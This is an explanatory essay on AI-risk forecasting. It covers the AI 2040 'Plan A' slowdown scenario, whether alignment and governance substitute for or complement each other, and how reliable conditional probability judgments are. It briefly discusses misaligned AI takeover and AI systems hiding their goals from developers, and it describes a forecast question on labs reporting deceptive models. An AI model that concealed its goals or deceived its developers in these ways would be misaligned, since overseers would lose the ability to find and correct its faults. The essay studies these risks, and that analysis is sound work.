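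The reader also pointed out that the need for governance is partly a question of how strict it has to be. Only drastic controls would work if a small team could secretly build superintelligence with a few chips, but much milder ones might be enough if building it takes a huge data center.

### Would a controlled slowdown be enough?

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes in detail what strong coordination might look like. The nonprofit became known for a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ended in disaster. In the new scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt is one of the report's six authors, so Plan A is not independent support for his estimates.

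Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies keep developing stronger AI under a shared limit, then pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centers. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

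Even then, the authors expect considerable risk. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, scenario co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. He thought it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%.

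Kokotajlo's 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for strong international cooperation. The two figures may refer to different outcomes, since "total catastrophe" could include disasters other than AI takeover, such as a war.

Kokotajlo also thought that a few months, or even a year, would probably not be enough time. One reason is that a misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer had to, so developers cannot rely on finding each fault and fixing it. They might also have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. He was not sure that even a decade would be enough, and thought it probably would not be if only humans did the research.

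Greenblatt and Larsen are also pessimistic about short delays. In their rough notes for *AI 2040*, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes, they consider a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. They call misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows their advice. This suggests they think many futures need more than a few months of work, although the phrase is too vague to place on Greenblatt's 2025 scale.

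Supporters and critics of Plan A disagree about how risk falls as governance improves. In reactions that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt calls the plan reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. On this view, risk falls gradually, and even a weak version of the deal is worth having.

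Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a much higher threshold. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and proceed. He thinks a complete halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, has a chance. He sees the main benefit of trying Plan A as the possibility that it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

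A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement took a similar position, putting the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the major companies continued much as usual. The reader thought that regulating the research while letting it proceed would barely reduce that chance, so governments should also restrict what researchers can publish. Plan A would instead make AI research public, partly so that outsiders could check whether companies were being safe.

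Many skeptics reject the premise of both plans. According to Mowshowitz, the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make sacrifices for a delay. In terms of the threshold model, these skeptics think the present supply already meets the need in nearly every future. Their risk curve is therefore nearly flat, and neither a slowdown nor a halt would lower it much.

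### A slowdown or a halt?

The dispute between the two plans is partly about whether AI systems can do useful alignment research. Suppose the problem needs 30 years of research at today's pace. A ten-year slowdown in which AI makes research ten times as fast for the last five years would provide 55 years' worth (5 + 50). If the AI systems' alignment work were worthless, the same slowdown would provide only ten years' worth, and a halt would have to last at least 30 years to be long enough.

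Kokotajlo thinks alignment research could take a few years with a billion aligned AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. Some critics answer that today's AI systems are not getting better at the kind of work that is the bottleneck in alignment research. They also worry that systems capable enough to do that work would already be too dangerous to trust.

The other main disagreement is about how long a deal would last. Eli Lifland, also an author of *AI 2040*, puts the chance that a slowdown or halt agreement dissolves or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35–40%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of failure would be 58–64% over ten years and 88–92% over 25 years, and some supporters of a halt want it to last longer than that. Lifland concludes that it is better to get useful work from AI systems as they improve while the deal holds. If the deal collapsed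 after three years, a slowdown would have produced more alignment research than a halt. He accepts that a halt is simpler at first, and that under a slowdown someone could misjudge the danger and let AI advance too quickly.

But the yearly risk might not stay constant. Another reader of the announcement suggested dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips. Rebuilding them and training leading AI systems again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a greater advantage.

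Delay also has dangers that the threshold model leaves out. *Introducing Plan A* explains that a government could use hidden chips to develop dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training runs would also become cheaper and harder to detect. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help prevent. If so, total risk could fall in the first years of a delay and rise again later. Alexander thinks these considerations favor a delay of decades at most.

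These comparisons are still tentative. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth, so the others may have hidden problems. In an online exchange about the two plans, he said the important thing is the curve relating the chance of alignment success to years of lead time. He thought the chance was substantially higher with years or decades of lead time than with none, and said his group was trying to survey the researchers it most respected on the question.

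### Why a curve gives only one side of the table

All of these estimates are individual judgments, mostly from people who are very concerned about AI. They give the risk at different levels of governance or effort, but average over how hard alignment is. Even a complete curve would therefore give only the averages along one side of the two-by-two table, not the values in its individual cells.

Greenblatt's end figures, 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, show how much this leaves open. If Plan E counts as inadequate governance and Plan A as adequate, and alignment has a 50% chance of being adequate under either, the two sets of invented answers below both average to those figures.

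| Neither (r00) | Alignment only (r10) | Governance only (r01) | Both (r11) | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 7% | 7% | +50 |
| 75% | 75% | 14% | 0% | −14 |

As long as alignment never raises the risk, these are the two extremes. The index could lie anywhere between them, so the factors could be substitutes or complements.

The assumption of equal chances is also doubtful, because the ten years are meant to give researchers time to solve alignment. Suppose a forecaster thinks only alignment matters, and puts the risk at 93.75% without adequate alignment and zero with it. If Plan A raised the chance of adequate alignment from 20% to 92.5%, the overall risk would fall from 75% to 7%, as in Greenblatt's estimates. But with alignment held constant, governance would have no effect in the table, so the index would be zero.

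## Can conditional forecasts show how a forecaster reasons?

A forecaster asked about a well-governed world has to imagine how governance became strong. Governments might have acted early out of caution, or they might have acted because an AI system had already killed thousands of people. In the second case, strong governance is evidence that AI is dangerous. A forecaster could therefore assign a high risk to a well-governed world while believing that governance saves lives, just as someone can expect more damage on a street with fire engines without believing that the engines caused it.

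### Learning that governance is strong and making it strong

"How likely is catastrophe if we learn that governance is strong?" is an evidential question, so forecasters should consider everything they could infer about the world from strong governance. If the question is instead about making governance strong, it is causal, and they should consider only what governance itself would change. A funder needs causal answers. McCaslin and colleagues asked for evidential ones, which suits a study of warning signs.

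Suppose a forecaster expects an early AI disaster in half of all futures. In the other half, AI never becomes capable of causing extinction, so the risk is zero. Governments rarely act without a disaster, so 90% of the futures with strong governance have had one, compared with 10% of those with weak governance.

| | Neither | Alignment only | Governance only | Both | I, in points | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
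| Risk after a disaster | 60% | 10% | 20% | 5% | +35 | 1.5 |
| Causal answers | 30% | 5% | 10% | 2.5% | +17.5 | 1.5 |
| Evidential answers | 6% | 1% | 18% | 4.5% | −8.5 | 1.5 |

The causal answers assume that someone changes governance without affecting the chance of an early disaster. That chance stays at half, so every risk in the top row is halved. Governance then lowers the risk by 20 points without adequate alignment and by 2.5 points with it, which makes the two substitutes. In the evidential answers, weak governance is a sign that no early disaster has happened, so the 60% risk in the top row falls to 6%, while strong governance is a sign that one has. Governance therefore seems to raise the risk by 12 points without adequate alignment and by 3.5 points with it. Because governance looks less harmful when alignment is adequate, the interaction index I is negative, and the same forecaster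 appears to treat the two as complements.

The ratio index R stays at 1.5 because the news about the disaster multiplies both well-governed risks by one amount and both badly governed risks by another. That no longer holds if disasters are also linked to alignment. Suppose only half of the futures with both protections had seen a disaster, which is plausible because a disaster suggests that alignment is poor. The last evidential answer would then be 2.5%, R would be 0.83, and alignment and governance would look like complements in ratios as well.

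An interviewer would probably notice a problem if a forecaster seemed to think governance tripled the risk. A weaker link between disasters and governance is harder to spot. If disasters had happened in 60% of strongly governed futures and 40% of weakly governed ones, the evidential answers would be 24%, 4%, 12% and 3%. Governance would look helpful, and the interviewer would have no sign that the index had dropped from +17.5 to +11. To address this, the interviewer could specify a reason for strong governance that is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, such as an unrelated change of government.

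### What averages hide

Averaging answers can mislead a researcher even when every answer is causal. Suppose half of a group thinks either protection is enough and answers 40%, 2%, 2% and 2%, in the order of the table above. The other half thinks both are needed and answers 40%, 40%, 40% and 2%. The group's averages are 40%, 21%, 21% and 2%, which match the additive forecaster's answers even though nobody in the group thinks the effects of the two protections add up.

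The same thing happens whatever high and low risks the two halves share. In percentage points, the index of an averaged table equals the average of the individual indices, so +38 and −38 cancel exactly here. Ratios do not cancel this way. R is 20 for the first half of the group and 0.05 for the second, but 0.18 for the averaged table, so a researcher using ratios would report that the group sees alignment and governance as complements.

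Medians hide a minority's view completely. If six people hold the first view and five hold the second, the medians are 40%, 2%, 2% and 2%, the same as if the five had not answered. One worried person can also dominate an average. Suppose nine skeptics think either factor is enough and answer 0.4%, 0.02%, 0.02% and 0.02%, while one concerned expert thinks both are needed and answers 40%, 40%, 40% and 2%. The average index is about −3.5 points, which indicates complements, although nine of the ten see substitutes.

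Separating the skeptics from the concerned experts does not solve the problem, because people within each camp also disagree. For every question in their survey, McCaslin and colleagues found at least one person who would learn little or nothing from the answer, even when others in the same camp would learn a lot. Readers therefore need each person's table to see which rules that person holds.

### How consistent were the answers?

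The forecasters in that survey often began with answers that could not all be true. For example, someone might put the overall risk of extinction at 1%, the chance of some event at 20%, and the risk of extinction if that event happens at 10%. These answers imply that the event and extinction are more likely to happen together (2%) than extinction is to happen at all (1%), an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

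The survey asked people to revise such answers only once per question, so the researchers later followed up with anyone whose answers were still inconsistent. The relative risk depends on which answer a person changes. In this example, it is 10 if they lower the event's chance to 10%, and 5 if they lower the conditional risk to 5%.

A check like this cannot catch a mistaken combination rule. Any four risks between 0 and 100% are consistent with one another, so a careless answer in one cell can change the result from substitutes to complements without contradicting the other three. To have a chance of noticing, an interviewer would also need to ask for something else, such as the overall forecast and the likelihood of each cell.

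The superforecasters also answered most of the questions twice, first in the quick ranking and then in the main survey two months later. The table gives the correlations between the rounds, where 1 would mean the answers kept the same pattern and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Judgment | Questions about 2030 | Questions about 2050–2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event | 0.37 | 0.5 |
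| Probability of extinction if it happens | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| How much the answer would teach the forecaster | 0.03 | 0.99 |

A few extreme answers can dominate a correlation, and they probably explain much of the contrast between the 2030 and 2050 questions. It would be odd if people could judge conditional risks reliably for 2050 but not for 2030. Among the 2030 questions, one person's score for the pathogen question fell from 43% of the maximum to 1.2%, and their score for the administrative lockout question rose from 1.8% to 25%. The researchers reworded the pathogen question between rounds but not the lockout question. Among the 2050 questions, the one about AI-caused deaths ranked first in both rounds because of a single extreme response.

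Results also varied from person to person. Of the seven people with data from both rounds, five had correlations of at least 0.9 between their two sets of scores for the later questions, but one had a correlation of −0.37. On the 2030 questions, only two people had correlations above 0.8, and the other five had correlations that were near zero or slightly negative. The comparison doesn't measure reliability alone, because people had far more time in the second round and could have reacted to news between rounds.

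When a forecaster's answers are unstable, the interaction index is less reliable than any single forecast because it combines four of them. If each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the error in the index has a standard deviation of 10 points. A forecaster whose considered answers are 40%, 20%, 20% and 8% has an index of +8, which indicates substitutes, but would appear to treat alignment and governance as complements about one time in five.

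### Does correcting inconsistent answers help?

People might do better on familiar subjects. In *A model of conditional probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) asked 62 students in Dublin about Irish weather. Each student answered 50 questions, such as how likely a random day is to be icy, and how likely it is to be icy if it is cold. Costello and Watts checked the answers of 60 students against rules of probability.

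One of these is Bayes' rule, under which the chance of cold weather times the chance of ice when it is cold must equal the chance of ice times the chance of cold when it is icy. The difference between the two sides averaged −1 point in one group of students and 0 points in the other. Individual students were much less exact, with standard deviations of 12 and 16 points. The students' direct estimates of how likely two kinds of weather were to occur together averaged about 12 points higher than their conditional estimates implied.

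Costello and Watts explain both results with random errors in memory, which cancel out in some formulas but not in others. Their findings suggest asking forecasters for the risk of catastrophe within each cell of the two-by-two table, rather than the chance that the cell and the catastrophe both occur. The likelihood of each cell is harder to ask about because the cell is already a combination. The students' estimates for pairs such as "cloudy and warm" and "cloudy and not warm" added up to about 24 percentage points more than their estimate for "cloudy" alone. McCaslin and colleagues guarded against this in the combinations survey by making sure each person's sixteen likelihoods added up to 100%.

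Forecasters have a mathematical reason to remove inconsistencies. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that, under scoring methods that reward people for stating the probabilities they actually believe, for any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set would score better whatever happens. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1% but extinction together with some event at 2%. If forecasts are penalized by their squared error, answering 1.5% to both would reduce the penalty in every possible outcome. The theorem does not make 1.5% a good forecast, since 30% for both would be just as consistent.

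People who are more consistent tend to be more accurate. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) had 82 members of the public and 186 poker experts estimate how often certain three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals, and do a matching task with colored balls. To avoid a built-in link, the researchers compared each person's consistency on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. Of 90 such correlations, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no clear link, but Zhu and colleagues calculate that a link would have been too weak to detect in some of those settings.

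*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of consistency, which is mildly encouraging about the skeptics. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures this skill. Researchers could give it to both camps.

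Researchers can also correct inconsistent answers instead of looking for people who are consistent to begin with. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes, learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and estimated the chance that a particular person belonged to each tribe. The four chances should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to more than 150%. Replacing each analyst's answers with the closest set that did add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, measured against answers calculated with Bayes' theorem.

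The improvement is weak evidence of the analysts' insight, since the same correction cut the error of randomly generated numbers by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. The correction usually lowers all four answers by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences among them, which a researcher would use to infer a combination rule.

### A warning sign that has probably appeared

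Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. Researchers can check whether people change their minds as they said they would, once a condition comes true. One of the 2030 questions in the conditional trees study concerned deceptive AI, and any of three developments would count as a "yes":

- A system from one of the top three AI labs does something its designers did not intend, and an inquiry reports that it deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or the people deploying it.
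- A system from one of those labs causes at least $10,000 of unintended damage, and an expert panel concludes that it was hiding its plan.
- A top lab publicly reports that one of its own state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, intentionally misrepresented its goals, or did something equivalent.

The eight skeptics gave this a 32% chance on average, and a "yes" would raise their forecasts of extinction by an average factor of 3.2. The five concerned experts who answered gave it a 66% chance, but a "yes" would raise their forecasts by a factor of only 1.1. They may have already expected deceptive AI, so they would learn little from seeing it.

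As of late 2026, the third development has almost certainly happened. It requires only a public statement by one lab, and does not depend on any damage, inquiry or panel. Leading labs now describe deceptive behavior in the safety reports they publish with new models, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cite models that lie to users as part of their case for a halt.

If people had reacted as they predicted and nothing else had changed, the skeptics' average forecast would have risen from 0.25% to about 0.8%, and the concerned experts' from 16.8% to about 18.5%. The skeptics' forecast would have risen more proportionally but less in percentage points, so the gap between the groups would have widened by about one point. These figures come from multiplying group averages, which do not describe any one person. A forecaster who gives an event a 32% chance cannot consistently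 let it multiply their risk forecast by more than 3.1, so a proper test would compare each person's later forecast with that person's own prediction.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the combinations survey of early 2024. By then, two of the seven superforecasters had raised their overall forecasts about fourfold. They could have been reacting to other news or to the exercise itself, so the increases do not test the deception question.

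A later survey would also have to establish what people had pictured when they answered. In their one-line summary of the question, McCaslin and colleagues describe a verdict of deception "after a costly incident", but the third development requires no incident. A skeptic who had imagined a costly incident could consistently leave their forecast unchanged after reading about deception in a laboratory test. And if every skeptic did triple their forecast, this would show that they understood their own reasoning, but the reasoning could still be wrong.

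### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of AI extinction have no sound basis, however carefully people make them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable past cases nor an established theory, so they have to rely on judgment.

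Those judgments vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

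Even a good track record is weak evidence of how well someone estimates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A skeptic's forecast of 0.1% could therefore be ten times too high, and no one could tell from their record.

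They object to using these numbers in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess does not provide one. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, so they could accept a study of how forecasters think alignment and governance combine, but they would object if a government used the results to justify halting AI development. A reader commented that the same uncertainty applies to the essay's own assertion that such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

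Another reader raised the causal problem. If humanity were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but people would still need to prepare. Forecasters can estimate the natural risk from asteroids by leaving out human efforts, but they can't do the same for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a good product. Conditional forecasts partly address this by specifying which protections are in place, provided that forecasters give causal answers.

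One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the pattern of a forecaster's answers may be useful even if their overall level is wrong. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 40% if neither alignment nor governance is adequate, 10% if only alignment is, and 20% if only governance is. Adequate alignment then lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and adequate governance lowers it by 20. If the true risks are all a hundred times smaller, the reductions are 0.3 and 0.2 points. A funder choosing between two equally expensive programs, one certain to make alignment adequate and the other certain to make governance adequate, should choose alignment in both cases. The absolute level still matters for deciding whether to fund either program instead of, say, malaria prevention.

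Relying on comparisons has some experimental support. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that recent work has found an advantage in deriving probabilities from people's judgments of how likely events are relative to one another. But forecasters have experienced neither extinction nor a well-governed world with unaligned AI. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that there is little evidence on how best to ask for them.

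The reply also assumes that a forecaster's errors multiply all four answers by the same amount. Narayanan and Kapoor's cautious forecaster, who never gives a probability below 1%, makes a different kind of error. If this forecaster believed the four risks were 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.08%, they would answer 1% every time, and a researcher would conclude that the forecaster thought neither alignment nor governance made any difference.
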